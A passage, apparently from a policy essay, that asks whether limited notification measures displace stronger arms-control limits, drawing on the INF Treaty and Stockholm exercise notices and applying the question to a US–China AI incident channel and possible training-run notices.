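But the INF Treaty removed those missiles a few years later, so the talks did not prevent a real limit. The lack of inspections after the nuclear convention and the health regulations is also weak evidence of substitution, because governments might have refused inspections even if they had never agreed to report anything. To show that a small step replaced a larger one, historians would need evidence that leaders were ready to accept limits and dropped them because the smaller step seemed enough, and none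 of the three histories clearly provides it.

The US–China incident channel does not show that notification measures displace stronger limits. President Trump opposed an AI slowdown because he wanted to win the race, and he would have had the same reason without a channel. The danger of displacement would be greater if public pressure grew and officials cited the channel as a reason to do nothing else.

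The contents of the notices may matter more than their number. A Stockholm notice gave an exercise's dates, map coordinates, and numbers of troops and tanks, so inspectors knew where to go and what to look for. The September agreement on AI does not specify what an incident message must contain. A training-run notice that gave the site, the number of chips and the dates would be closer to the Stockholm model, even if nobody was yet allowed to check it.
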